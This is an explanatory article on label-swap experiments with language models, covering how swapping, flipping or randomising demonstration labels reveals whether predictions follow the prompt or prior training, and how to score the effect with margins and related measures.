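# Label-swap tests: checking whether a model's predictions follow the examples in its prompt or what it learned in training

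## Demonstrations, labels and what a model already knows

A label-swap test is an experiment on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The experimenter gives the model a few labelled examples and a new item to label, then swaps the labels on the examples and asks again. If the answer changes with the labels, the model is drawing on the examples. If it stays the same, the answer probably comes from something the model learned in training. A model can also draw on both, and this may show only in the probabilities it gives each label.

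### A prompt and its swapped version

The text that a model receives is its prompt. Here is a short one that asks for a verdict on a film review:

```
Review: A warm, funny film with a wonderful cast.
Label: positive

Review: Two hours of my life that I will never get back.
Label: negative

Review: The plot makes no sense and the jokes fall flat.
Label: negative

Review: I left the cinema smiling.
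Label: positive

Review: The ending moved me to tears and I would happily watch it again.
Label:
```

The four reviews that come with labels are the demonstrations. The last review, which has none, is the query. The model has to continue the text after the final "Label:", and most people would write "positive" there. Now exchange the two label words throughout:

```
Review: A warm, funny film with a wonderful cast.
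Label: negative

Review: Two hours of my life that I will never get back.
Label: positive

Review: The plot makes no sense and the jokes fall flat.
Label: positive

Review: I left the cinema smiling.
Label: negative

Review: The ending moved me to tears and I would happily watch it again.
Label:
```

Someone who follows these demonstrations will answer "negative", because they label praise "negative", but someone who assumes the labels are a mistake, or who ignores which label goes with which review, will still answer "positive". The prompts differ only in their label assignment, the rule for which word stands for which kind of review. Demonstrations like those in the second prompt have reversed labels, which contradict what the words ordinarily mean.

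Demonstrations supply more than a label assignment, so it matters that the swap changes only that assignment. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) lists four things a model could take from them: the pairing of inputs with labels, the kind of text the inputs are, the set of possible labels, and the format in which an input precedes its label. Both prompts above contain short film reviews, the same two label words and the same layout, and differ only in the pairing.

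### How a model gives its answer

Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. They are the same for both prompts, so the demonstrations can affect the answer only as text that comes before it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced the term in-context learning for doing a task from material in the prompt without changing the weights. They called a prompt few-shot if it contains several demonstrations (typically 10 to 100 in their work), one-shot if it contains one, and zero-shot if it contains only an instruction. In a footnote, they leave open whether this "learning" means picking up a new task from the prompt or only recognising a pattern the model met in training.

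A model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To turn this into a classification, the experimenter picks the label word with the highest probability. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) does this for film reviews with the labels "Positive" and "Negative".

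Suppose that after the first prompt the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.60 and "negative" 0.15, with the remaining 0.25 going to everything else it might have written, such as "good" or "mixed". After the second prompt, the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" are 0.45 and 0.30. The classification is "positive" both times, but the ratio between the two probabilities falls from 4:1 to 3:2. Someone who recorded only the chosen word would miss this change and report that the swap had no effect. The margin, which is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, would show it. Some label-swap tests use the margin, while others count only the chosen labels.

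A label word may be split into several tokens. Its probability is then the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. If a vocabulary splits "negative" into two tokens with probabilities 0.20 and 0.90, the word's probability is 0.18. *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering (2024)* uses a prompt that asks Llama 2 whether a film review is positive or negative. The model's vocabulary has no single tokens for "Positive" and "Negative", so the experimenters scored "Pos" and "Neg" instead. The vocabulary contains "Neg" with a space in front but apparently not without one, so looking up the form without the space returns zero for every review, whatever the model would have answered.

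A standard way to score a model is to compare the probabilities of fixed answers. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the procedure, which is to compute the log-probability of each possible answer given the prompt and count the highest as the model's choice. This requires access to the probabilities, which the companies that sell models do not always give. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) could not obtain them for models with unpublished weights, so it had those models write an answer and scored the text. A swap test on such a model can still count how often the answer changes, but it will miss a shift in the odds like the one from 4:1 to 3:2 unless the experimenter can recover the probabilities another way.

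### Why a correct answer does not reveal its source

Suppose a model labels 90 out of 100 film reviews correctly when given ordinary demonstrations, which pair praise with "positive". The model could be following the demonstrations, or it could be relying on the everyday meaning of "positive", which already describes a favourable review. It has also very likely seen plenty of film criticism in training, so a phrase such as "moved me to tears" may lead to a favourable verdict without any help from the prompt. Because these influences all favour the same answer, we can't separate their effects by counting correct answers.

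Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, make the same argument about models that sort political texts into categories. A correct label might come from the written definition of the category, from what the model associates with the category's name, or from the demonstrations. Ordinary evaluation cannot show which of these the model used, because all three normally imply the same label.

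Common practice increases the overlap. For tasks with two classes, Brown and colleagues gave the options meaningful names, such as "True" and "False", instead of 0 and 1. This is sensible when the goal is the best possible answers, but the label words then give the model part of the solution.

The swap puts these influences in conflict. For example, one model might answer only from the pairs in the demonstrations and another only from the ordinary meaning of the words, with each labeling 90 of 100 reviews correctly. If we then reverse the labels in the demonstrations but still count "positive" as the correct answer for praise, the model that follows the pairs gets 10 right, because it applies the reversed rule to the 90 reviews it reads correctly. The model that follows word meaning still gets 90. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei and Zhou, 2023) uses this convention,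 so a fall in accuracy there means that a model has followed its demonstrations, though it is easy to misread as failure.

A model's prior preference is the answer it favours because of its training. Researchers usually estimate it by removing the demonstrations and seeing what the model predicts for the query alone. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, use these predictions as the starting point that demonstrations would have to overcome. Without its demonstrations, however, the film prompt is just a review followed by "Label:", and nothing in it indicates that the answer should be "positive" or "negative" rather than "drama" or "four stars". The model may then give both label words tiny probabilities, and comparing them is weak evidence of how it treats reviews.

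*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) keeps an instruction in every prompt that asks the model to classify the review's sentiment as POS or NEG. This makes the estimate cleaner but the swap harder to interpret, because reversed demonstrations then contradict an explicit request as well as the meaning of the labels. A model that keeps the labels' usual meanings may simply be following the instruction.

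Reversed demonstrations contradict only part of what a model learned in training, the link between favourable reviews and the word "positive". To follow the reversed labels, the model must still tell praise from complaint, and four reviews are hardly enough to teach it that from nothing. A model that answers "negative" to the tearful review has dropped the link for that one prompt, but it still uses the rest of what it learned about reviews.

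### Task recognition and task learning

Brown and colleagues suspected that in-context learning covers a range of cases. They argued that the ability to translate must come from training, while using a made-up word that the prompt has just defined looks much more like something learned from the prompt. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) defined the two ends of this range, and later work has used its definitions.

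Task recognition is the use of demonstrations to identify a task that the model already learned in training. A few film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, which the model can then do without checking which label goes with which review. Pan and colleagues give the example of a prompt that labels a great movie negative. A model that only recognises the task can ignore the error and classify the next review correctly.

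Their formal definition states exactly what such a model ignores. Write *y* for the answer. Under task recognition alone,

*p*(*y* | query, demonstration pairs) = *p*(*y* | query, demonstration texts, demonstration labels).

The right-hand side keeps the texts and the labels but not the information about which belongs to which. The two film prompts contain the same reviews, and both contain "positive" twice and "negative" twice, so a model that only recognised the task would give the same probabilities after either prompt. The changed pairing is the obvious candidate to explain any difference, but the swap also changed the order of the label words, so that the last one before the query is now "negative". A model that tends to repeat the latest label would respond to that too.

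Task learning means using the demonstrations to learn a new mapping from inputs to labels. Pan and colleagues isolate it by replacing the label words with numbers, letters or symbols. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, use invented words, with "foo" following pleasant sentences and "bar" following unpleasant ones. The model cannot have learned this assignment in training, so it has to get it from the prompt.

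A model learns a good deal about pleasantness in training, however, and Kossen and colleagues built a task that depends less on such prior learning. They took private messages that two of them had written and had models predict who wrote each one. A model may have learned in training what identifying an author generally involves, but it cannot have learned how these two people write in private. It can therefore learn both the distinction between the two writers and the labels only from the demonstrations.

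With true labels on the demonstrations, recognition and learning operate together. The boundary between them is also less firm than the definitions suggest. Pan and colleagues concede that a model given abstract labels might be matching the demonstrations to a concept from training and attaching the new symbols to it, which one could call an advanced form of task recognition. That description fits the "foo" and "bar" prompts fairly well, but the private messages less well.

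The definition of task recognition also varies between papers. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, use the term more narrowly, to mean identifying the possible labels. A model that has worked out that the answer must be "positive" or "negative" has recognised the task, and using the demonstrated mapping to choose between the two words is task learning. For Pan and colleagues, answering "positive" after the swapped film prompt counts as recognition because the model has fallen back on its prior preference. For Yang and colleagues, either answer would show recognition.

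### Who needs to know

Evaluators have relied on prompts with demonstrations for years, especially for models that have not yet had the later training that turns them into assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes comparing answer probabilities as more common at that stage and matching written answers as standard afterwards. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) still uses demonstrations, giving the same ones to every saved version of every model it tests and computing the log-probability of each answer option. Identical demonstrations make the scores comparable. A later version could score higher because it has learned more about the subject or because it makes better use of examples, and the scores don't show which. Only better use of examples would be a reason to expect improvement on a task that is new to the model.

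Researchers who use models to label data need to know whether the labels measure what they are meant to measure. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models label texts from 14 published political science studies, using the same written coding rules as human coders. Such rules often give a familiar word a special sense. For example, a film scholar might count a review as positive only if it recommends the film to families. A model that uses the everyday sense of "positive" will agree with the scholar on most reviews but mislabel the ones the scholar wrote the rule for. Mishra and colleagues point out that a model can reproduce earlier human labels and still fail to apply the researcher's definition, and that the risk is greatest when the definition changes.

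Some people steer a model by showing it examples of what they want. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for users of its Claude models, calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of the output, and recommends varying them so that the model does not pick up unintended patterns. Examples are easy to follow when they ask for what the model would tend to do anyway. They are harder to follow if, for instance, a support team uses "urgent" only for billing complaints, because the examples then have to override the word's ordinary meaning. Kossen and colleagues note that the same issue arises in proposals to use in-context learning for alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend, because these proposals depend on the prompt being able to change the model's behaviour enough.

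## Choosing how to relabel the demonstrations

An experimenter can swap the two labels throughout a prompt, flip the labels of only some demonstrations, draw labels at random, replace them with meaningless words, or remove them. Each change leaves different information in the prompt, so the same accuracy can mean different things depending on the change.

Take again two models that each label 90% of film reviews correctly when the demonstrations have their natural labels, one relying only on its prior preference and the other only on the demonstrations. If we count the original answers as correct (or, for arbitrary labels, the answers that fit the prompt's assignment), the two models would score as follows:

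| Manipulation | What stays fixed | What changes | Prior preference only | Demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full swap | Texts, order, layout, set of label words | Which word stands for which class | 90% | 10% |
| Partial flipping | As for a full swap | Share of demonstrations with the correct label | 90% at every share | Falls from 90% to 10% as the flipped share rises |
| Random labels | Texts, order, layout, set of possible labels | The pairing follows no rule, and label counts may shift | 90% | 50% on average |
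| Arbitrary labels, both directions | Texts, order, layout | The label words | 50%, averaged over the two directions | 90% in each direction |
| Permutation, three or more classes | As for a full swap | Which word stands for which class | 90% | 10% or less |
| Labels removed | Texts and their order | Label words, pairing and layout all go | 90%, if the model can still tell which answers are allowed | 50%, because there is no rule to follow |

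### Full swaps and partial flips

In a full swap, every demonstration keeps its text and position, and only the label words trade places. Mishra and colleagues also hold constant the query, the number of demonstrations, the order in which the prompt lists the categories, the instructions, and the rules for generating and reading the answer. They select demonstrations by similarity to the query and attach the labels afterwards, so relabelling cannot change which texts the model sees. Gao and Gao use label words that are almost all single tokens, so a prompt and its swapped version match token for token except at the labels.

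A swap can still change how often each label appears. If the prompt contains three positive reviews and one negative review, swapping their labels produces three "negative" labels and one "positive". A model that favours the more frequent label would then change its answer and appear to be following the demonstrations. Using equal numbers of demonstrations from each class avoids this problem.

Partial flipping swaps the labels in only some demonstrations. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues increased the share of flipped labels from 0 to 100%. Min and colleagues report the share of correct labels instead, so 25% flipped in Wei's paper corresponds to 75% correct in Min's.

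A model that relies only on its prior preference would have the same accuracy however many labels are flipped. The accuracy of a model that follows the demonstrations depends on how it handles disagreement among them. If it follows the majority, it scores 90% until half the labels are flipped and 10% after that. If it follows the flipped and unflipped demonstrations in proportion to their numbers, its accuracy falls steadily. With a quarter of the labels flipped, it scores 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%, while the majority follower still scores 90%. Constant accuracy over the first few flips is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the labels.

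*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) summarises such a curve by fitting a straight line,

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × *s*,

where *s* is the percentage of demonstrations with correct labels. The slope β₁ is the number of percentage points of accuracy lost for each percentage point of labels made wrong. It would be 0 for the model that relies on prior preference and 0.8 for the proportional follower. The paper found slopes from slightly below zero up to 0.815, depending on the dataset. A straight line describes a majority follower badly, because its accuracy drops all at once, so it is worth plotting the points as well.

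### Why random labels are not a weak swap

If the experimenter draws random labels uniformly from *K* classes, about 1/*K* of them will be correct by chance. With two classes, about half the demonstrations containing praise are labeled "positive" and half "negative", so there is no consistent rule to follow. Reversed labels are as consistent as the natural ones, but they follow the opposite rule. This is why the model that relies only on demonstrations drops to 50% with random labels and to 10% with reversed ones.

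If a model's accuracy stays at 90% when the demonstrations have random labels, we know that it doesn't need correct labels to do the task. We still don't know whether it would follow labels that were consistently swapped, because in a two-class task about half of the random labels are correct.

With more classes, a larger share of random labels is wrong, but chance accuracy is also lower. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* reports results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, with random labels. It scored 28.08% on TREC, a set of questions in six categories, and 53.58% on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences in two categories. Guessing evenly among the labels would give about 17% and 50%, so the TREC score is further above chance even though it is lower.

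Small prompts have another problem. With two classes and four demonstrations, the number of correct random labels varies a good deal from draw to draw:

| Correct labels out of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |

If four demonstrations each get one of two labels at random, at least three labels are correct with probability 5/16, which makes the prompt mostly an ordinary one. At most one is correct with the same probability, which makes the prompt mostly reversed. Only 6 of the 16 possible draws give the even split between correct and incorrect labels that "random labels" suggests. An experimenter who makes one draw and uses it for every query will usually test a prompt that leans one way. Longer prompts reduce this risk. With 16 demonstrations, the probability that at least 12 labels are correct is under 4%.

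Averaging over many draws helps, but fixing the split in advance is simpler. If the prompt contains two positive and two negative reviews, giving the wrong label to one of each leaves exactly half the labels correct, and each label word still appears twice.

Papers also differ in how they draw random labels. Pan and colleagues and Min and colleagues draw uniformly from the possible labels, while Kossen and colleagues draw from the labels in the training set, so common labels come up more often. If 80% of reviews are positive and the rest are negative, a label drawn from the training set is correct with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, compared with 0.50 for a uniform draw. Min and colleagues also tried drawing labels at their true frequencies, and in one set-up with GPT-J this reduced the drop in performance from random labels from 5.0 to 3.5 percentage points. At least part of that difference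 could be because more of the labels were still correct.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, shuffled the existing answers among the demonstrations. This keeps the label counts fixed, but it can fail to randomize the labels in short prompts. For example, two "positive" and two "negative" labels have only six possible arrangements, including one that leaves every label correct and one that swaps every label.

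### Arbitrary labels in both directions

With labels such as "foo" and "bar", or "A" and "B", a model that relies on what it learned in training may still recognise praise, but it has no basis for choosing which label to give it.

Replacing the labels with new words assumes that those words are neutral, and they may not be. Pan and colleagues found that even "0" has a negative association, so they drew a new label assignment for every prompt. Kossen and colleagues tested both assignments, replacing (negative, positive) with (A, B) in one and (B, A) in the other.

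Testing only one direction can be misleading. A model that ignores its demonstrations but weakly associates "A" with bad reviews might score 60% when "A" stands for negative, which looks like modest learning, but it would score 40% when "B" stands for negative. Its average is 50%, the same as guessing, because it learned nothing from the prompt. In Kossen and colleagues' experiments, models performed about equally well in both directions, which suggests that "A" and "B" were close to neutral there.

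The rest of the prompt should stay the same when the labels change. When Pan and colleagues used arbitrary labels, they also removed any wording that described the task. This kept the instructions from revealing the task, but their prompts with natural labels and their prompts with arbitrary labels then differed in two ways, and either difference could cause a drop in accuracy.

Arbitrary labels must also be consistent, with each class keeping the same label throughout the prompt. Min and colleagues tested prompts in which they paired each text at random with an English word, such as "unanimity" or "wave". Because the pairing was random, these prompts contained no mapping to learn. The researchers used them to measure how much a model gains from seeing the actual label words.

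### Permutations for three or more classes

With three or more classes, there are several ways to swap the labels. Suppose the labels for financial news are "negative", "neutral" and "positive". Reversing their order exchanges "negative" and "positive" but leaves "neutral" unchanged, so the neutral demonstrations still agree with the model's prior preference. Kossen and colleagues rotated the labels instead, so negative items became "neutral", neutral items became "positive", and positive items became "negative".

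A permutation that leaves nothing in its original place is called a derangement. Three classes have two derangements (rotating the labels one way or the other), four classes have nine, and six have 265.

Trying several reassignments is worthwhile because some are probably easier to follow than others. For business news, the label "science and technology" is a closer fit than "sports". Results varied considerably when Mishra and colleagues reassigned written definitions, rather than demonstration labels, among 12 categories of political violence. Over ten derangements, Mistral-7B followed the reassigned definitions 12.87% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so a single derangement could have given half or one and a half times that average.

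An experimenter can arrange the *K* labels in a circle and shift them by one place, then by two, and so on up to *K* − 1 places. Across these shifts, each label stands for every other class exactly once. Six labels therefore need only five shifts, not all 265 derangements.

These shifts also make it easy to calculate what a perfect follower would score. Let *a* be its accuracy with natural labels, and suppose that it reads the texts equally well after relabelling. With two classes, it scores 1 − *a* against the original answers, because the swap turns each of its mistakes into the original answer. With more classes, a mistake turns into the original answer only if the permutation happens to map the class the model wrongly chose onto the right label. This happens in exactly one of the *K* − 1 shifts, so the average accuracy is

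(1 − *a*) / (*K* − 1).

A follower that scores 80% on four classes with natural labels would therefore average 6.7% after relabelling, where the two-class formula would give 20%.

Drawing each wrong label separately resembles a permutation. Min and colleagues did this when they set the share of correct labels to 0%. With two classes, this is a full swap because each example has only one possible wrong label. With four classes, one sports article may get the label "business" and the next "world", so the demonstrations show only which labels are wrong and supply no new rule.

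Mishra and colleagues also swapped just two of many labels, such as "protest" and "rally". This suits a researcher concerned with one pair of categories, but its effect on overall accuracy is limited by how common those categories are. The swapped pair covered about 87% of the development documents in their protest data and only 18% in their party manifesto data. Even a model that followed the swapped labels perfectly would barely change its overall score on the manifestos, so it makes sense to report results for the affected categories separately.

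### Demonstrations without labels

Removing the labels is the most drastic of these changes. Min and colleagues did this by giving the model only the texts of the demonstrations, one after another. This removes the pairing of texts with labels, the label words themselves, and the pattern of a text followed by a label, so any of these losses could explain a drop in accuracy. A model with a strong prior preference may fail only because the prompt no longer shows what kind of answer to give.

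Min and colleagues also tested a prompt with labels but no texts, and one that kept the layout but replaced every label with the word "answer". Comparing such versions helps show what a model needs from its demonstrations besides the mapping from texts to labels, but none of them can show which of two conflicting mappings the model would follow.

### Which answers count as correct

Papers differ in which labels they count as correct, so a reader who compares them without checking could mistake identical behaviour for opposite results. Wei and colleagues score against the original labels, so a model that gets 80% accuracy with natural labels and follows the swap perfectly would drop to 20% when all the labels are swapped. Kossen and colleagues score against the replacement labels, so the same model would stay at 80%. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) also scores in a way that requires a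 model to follow the prompt's exchanged labels to do well.

Some papers use both conventions. Wang and colleagues expect the original answer when they randomise the labels and the flipped answer when they flip them consistently. Mishra and colleagues use both in one table, where the target depends on whether the prompt contains reassigned definitions.

With two classes, each score is 100% minus the other, provided that every answer is one of the two labels. Krishna Kumar reports both scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with eight reversed demonstrations. On SST-2, 47.4% of its answers matched the original label and 52.6% the reversed one. On SNLI, where the model must choose among three possible relations between two sentences, 53.9% matched the original label and 23.8% the one that the demonstrations supported. The remaining 22.3% matched neither, which a paper reporting only one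 score would not show. Mishra and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting every answer as original, reassigned, other or invalid.

Krishna Kumar's main measure, the "semantic override rate", counts answers that match both the original label and the reversed one. After a full swap, these two labels differ for every query, so no answer can match both. Even a model that followed its demonstrations perfectly would score zero, so the reported rate of exactly zero is no evidence that small models cannot follow theirs.

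### Matching the manipulation to the question

A full swap of meaningful labels, or several shifts if there are more than two classes, tests whether demonstrations can override what a model learned in training. Arbitrary labels in both directions are better for testing whether it can learn a new assignment at all. Someone whose examples contain labelling errors should flip about as many labels as they expect to be wrong. Random labels, preferably with a fixed split, show how well a model does through task recognition alone.

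It is often useful to test the same texts with both a full swap and arbitrary labels. If a model still labels praise "positive" after a full swap, its prior preference may have outweighed the demonstrations, or it may have been unable to learn the rule from them. If it does well when the labels are "foo" and "bar", it can learn a rule from those texts, so prior preference is the more likely explanation. If it scores no better than chance with those labels too, it is worth trying more demonstrations or an easier task before attributing the swap result to prior preference.

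## Scoring the effect of a swap

The simplest score for a swap test is the share of queries whose answer changes when the labels in the prompt are swapped. It requires only the model's answers, and it describes what a user would see. However, an answer changes only when the other label becomes more probable, so the score depends on how far apart the two labels' probabilities were before the swap as well as on how much the swap changed them.

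### What a count of changed answers leaves out

In the film example, the odds of "positive" against "negative" fell from 4:1 to 3:2, and the answer stayed the same. If the odds for another review go from 11:10 to 10:11, they barely change, but the answer does, so only the second review adds to the count. A model that is nearly undecided about many reviews can therefore get a higher count than one that responds strongly to its demonstrations but also has a strong prior preference.

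With more than two labels, a model can also change its answer to a label that doesn't match the swap. When Mishra and colleagues exchange two labels, they count only predictions that change from one of those labels to the other. For example, if the swap exchanges "protest" and "rally", a change from "protest" to "march" does not count as following the swap.

Accuracy has a similar weakness. When labels are reversed, Wei and colleagues treat a fall in accuracy to guessing level as a sign that the model has removed its prior preference, and a fall well below that as a sign that it has overridden it. But a model that scores 50% might be responding to nothing, or two strong influences on it might be cancelling each other out.

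The count is still worth reporting alongside a finer score. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) uses both the share of cases in which an intervention reverses the preferred label and the average difference between the two labels' scores. The average picks up small shifts, and the share shows whether they are large enough to change predictions.

### The margin

The finer score for a swap test is the margin,

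margin = log *p*(one label) − log *p*(the other label).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A margin of 0 means the labels are equally likely, 0.69 means odds of 2:1, 2 means about 7:1, and 5 means about 150:1. In the film example, the margin in favour of "positive" falls from 1.39 to 0.41, a shift of 0.98 nats.

When each label is a single token, the margin also equals the difference between the two labels' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The conversion uses the same divisor for every token, so the divisor cancels when one label's log probability is subtracted from the other's. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments on the inner workings of models, recommends the logit difference partly because it is unaffected by anything that raises both answers' logits equally. This helps in a swap test because demonstrations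 make both label words more likely simply by including them.

Probability is a poor scale near 0 and 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a rise from 99% to 99.9999%. Probability and log-probability each change by only 0.01, but the odds go from 99:1 to 999,999:1, a change of 9.2 nats in log-odds. Many predictions are this close to 0 or 1. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), an experiment on moral judgements, the model gave "acceptable" a probability below 0.1 in 59% of cases, so even a large shift in log-odds could look negligible as a difference in probability.

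Another reason to use logarithms is that separate influences may simply add up. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model in-context learning with Bayes' rule, which in logarithmic form is

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log-likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the model's odds between the labels without the prompt, and the likelihood ratio is the evidence that the prompt adds. If the model's label odds are the product of the two, the same demonstrations shift the margin by the same amount whether the prior preference is weak or strong, but the change in probability depends on the starting probability.

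### Log-likelihood and entropy

Kossen and colleagues use two related scores. They rescale the label probabilities to add up to 1, then take the logarithm of the probability of the label they count as correct. The average over queries is the log-likelihood. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the labels:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*.

In the film example, the rescaled probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20 before the swap and 0.60 and 0.40 after it. If we count the label that the demonstrations support as correct, the log-likelihood falls from log 0.80 = −0.22 to log 0.40 = −0.92. The entropy rises from 0.50 to 0.67, close to its maximum of 0.69 for two labels.

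Both scores show changes that accuracy does not. When Kossen and colleagues gave Falcon models increasing numbers of correctly labelled film reviews, accuracy soon levelled off while the log-likelihood kept improving. A log-likelihood needs a baseline, and theirs always gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the data. This baseline scores −0.69 when two classes are equally common and −0.50 when one makes up 80% of the data, so the same log-likelihood can be good on one dataset and poor on another.

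Log-likelihood is also more sensitive to changes in the margin when the model is confidently wrong than when it is confidently right. With two labels, raising the margin for the correct label from 5 to 7 nats improves the log-likelihood by only 0.006, while lowering the margin from −5 to −7 reduces the log-likelihood by almost 2. A few confident failures can therefore dominate the average. Entropy doesn't depend on which label is more probable, so probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 give the same entropy whichever label comes first. It can show that a swap made a model less certain, but not which labels the model followed.

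### Splitting the margin in two

Gao and Gao separate the influence of the demonstrations from that of word meaning by comparing each prompt with its swapped version. In each version, they measure the margin of the label that the demonstrations support over the other label. For a favourable review, this is the margin of "positive" over "negative" before the swap and of "negative" over "positive" after it.

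Write *R* for what the demonstrations contribute to the margin and *P* for what word meaning contributes. With natural labels both parts favour the same answer. After the swap, *R* favours the label that the demonstrations support and *P* favours the other one:

natural margin = *R* + *P*

swapped margin = *R* − *P*

Adding and subtracting these equations gives

*R* = (natural margin + swapped margin) / 2

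*P* = (natural margin − swapped margin) / 2.

In the film example, the natural margin is 1.39. After the swap, "positive" still leads by 0.41, so the margin for "negative", which the demonstrations now support, is −0.41. Then *R* = (1.39 − 0.41) / 2 = 0.49 and *P* = (1.39 + 0.41) / 2 = 0.90. The demonstrations influence this answer a little over half as strongly as word meaning does. When both parts are positive, the answer changes only if *R* is larger than *P*.

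Gao and Gao measured both parts on four tasks: telling animals from food, English from Spanish, questions from statements, and good from bad sentiment. Each prompt had twelve demonstrations, and each of 96 pairs consisted of a prompt with natural labels and the same prompt with the two label words swapped. In three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, which had not yet been trained as assistants, *R* was about 2.7 to 2.9 nats and *P* was about 2.2 to 2.7 nats.

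With natural labels, the two parts add up to margins of 4.9 to 5.4 nats, but with swapped labels they nearly cancel. In Qwen3-4B, the swapped margin is 2.87 − 2.52 = 0.35 nats, or odds of about 1.4:1. Either part alone would produce odds of more than 12:1, but the swapped margin alone would make the model seem almost indifferent.

Gao and Gao also report values for other sizes of the same model and for the version of Qwen3-4B trained to follow instructions:

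| Model | Natural margin | Swapped margin | *R* | *P* | *P*/*R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-trained | 14.05 | 0.55 | 7.30 | 6.75 | 0.92 |

The margins in the last row are the sum and difference of *R* and *P*. From the 0.6B model to the 4B model, *R* rises by 1.8 nats, but the swapped margin rises by less than 0.4. Instruction training multiplies both *R* and *P* by about 2.5, and the swapped margin again hardly changes. It makes sense to report *R* and *P* separately, because neither the swapped margin nor the ratio shows how strong the two influences are.

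In Krishna Kumar's experiment, about half of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers on film reviews followed the reversed labels. Krishna Kumar describes such answers as incoherent, but a model with *R* and *P* of similar size would also divide its answers about evenly. The experiment recorded only written answers, so its results are consistent with both explanations. The split into *R* and *P* also fits Kossen and colleagues' finding that large models followed swapped labels better than chance but were less certain than with natural ones. If *R* and *P* are both positive, the score with swapped labels, *R* − *P*, is always closer to zero than the score with natural labels, *R* + *P*.

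Experimenters measure *P* with demonstrations in the prompt, which may strengthen the link to word meaning by making the task clear, so *P* is not the same as the preference a model shows without demonstrations. Subtracting the margin with arbitrary labels from the margin with natural labels does not give *P* either. In Qwen3-4B, the margin was 5.40 nats with natural labels and 1.62 nats with labels such as "foo" and "bar". The difference is 3.78 nats, 50% more than the *P* of 2.52, apparently because the demonstrations have a stronger effect when the labels are real words.

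An average can also hide large differences between queries. A mean swapped margin of zero could come from margins that are all near zero, or from half at +3 and half at −3. Plotting *R* and *P* for each pair of prompts would show which.

### Separating label bias and order effects

The two formulas treat the whole margin as the effect of demonstrations and word meaning. A model may also be biased toward the word "positive" whatever the review says, or toward the last label in the prompt. Testing queries from both classes can separate these effects. This extension is not in Gao and Gao's paper and needs only a little more algebra.

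Let A and B be the two label words, and always score the margin in the same direction:

*s* = log *p*(A) − log *p*(B).

Let *c* be +1 for a query whose natural label is A and −1 for one whose natural label is B. Let *z* be +1 when the demonstrations have natural labels and −1 when they have swapped ones. Then write

*s* = *b* + *Pc* + *Rcz* + *rz*.

The label bias *b* is the same in every prompt. *P* depends on the query's class but not on the swap. *R* depends on both, because together they determine which label the demonstrations support. *r* changes with the label assignment but not with the query. It includes the model's tendency to favor the most recent label and the most frequent one, since a swap can change both. These effects can be large. Reordering the demonstrations moved the margin by more than a nat on half of Gao and Gao's prompts.

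Take *b* = 0.5, *P* = 1.0, *R* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.6, with A as "positive" and B as "negative":

| Query | Demonstration labels | *b* | *Pc* | *Rcz* | *rz* | *s* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable (*c* = +1) | Natural (*z* = +1) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.9 | positive |
| Favourable (*c* = +1) | Swapped (*z* = −1) | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 | positive |
| Unfavourable (*c* = −1) | Natural (*z* = +1) | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.7 | negative |
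| Unfavourable (*c* = −1) | Swapped (*z* = −1) | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 | negative |

The swap changes no answers, so a count would put the effect of the demonstrations at zero even though *R* is 0.8.

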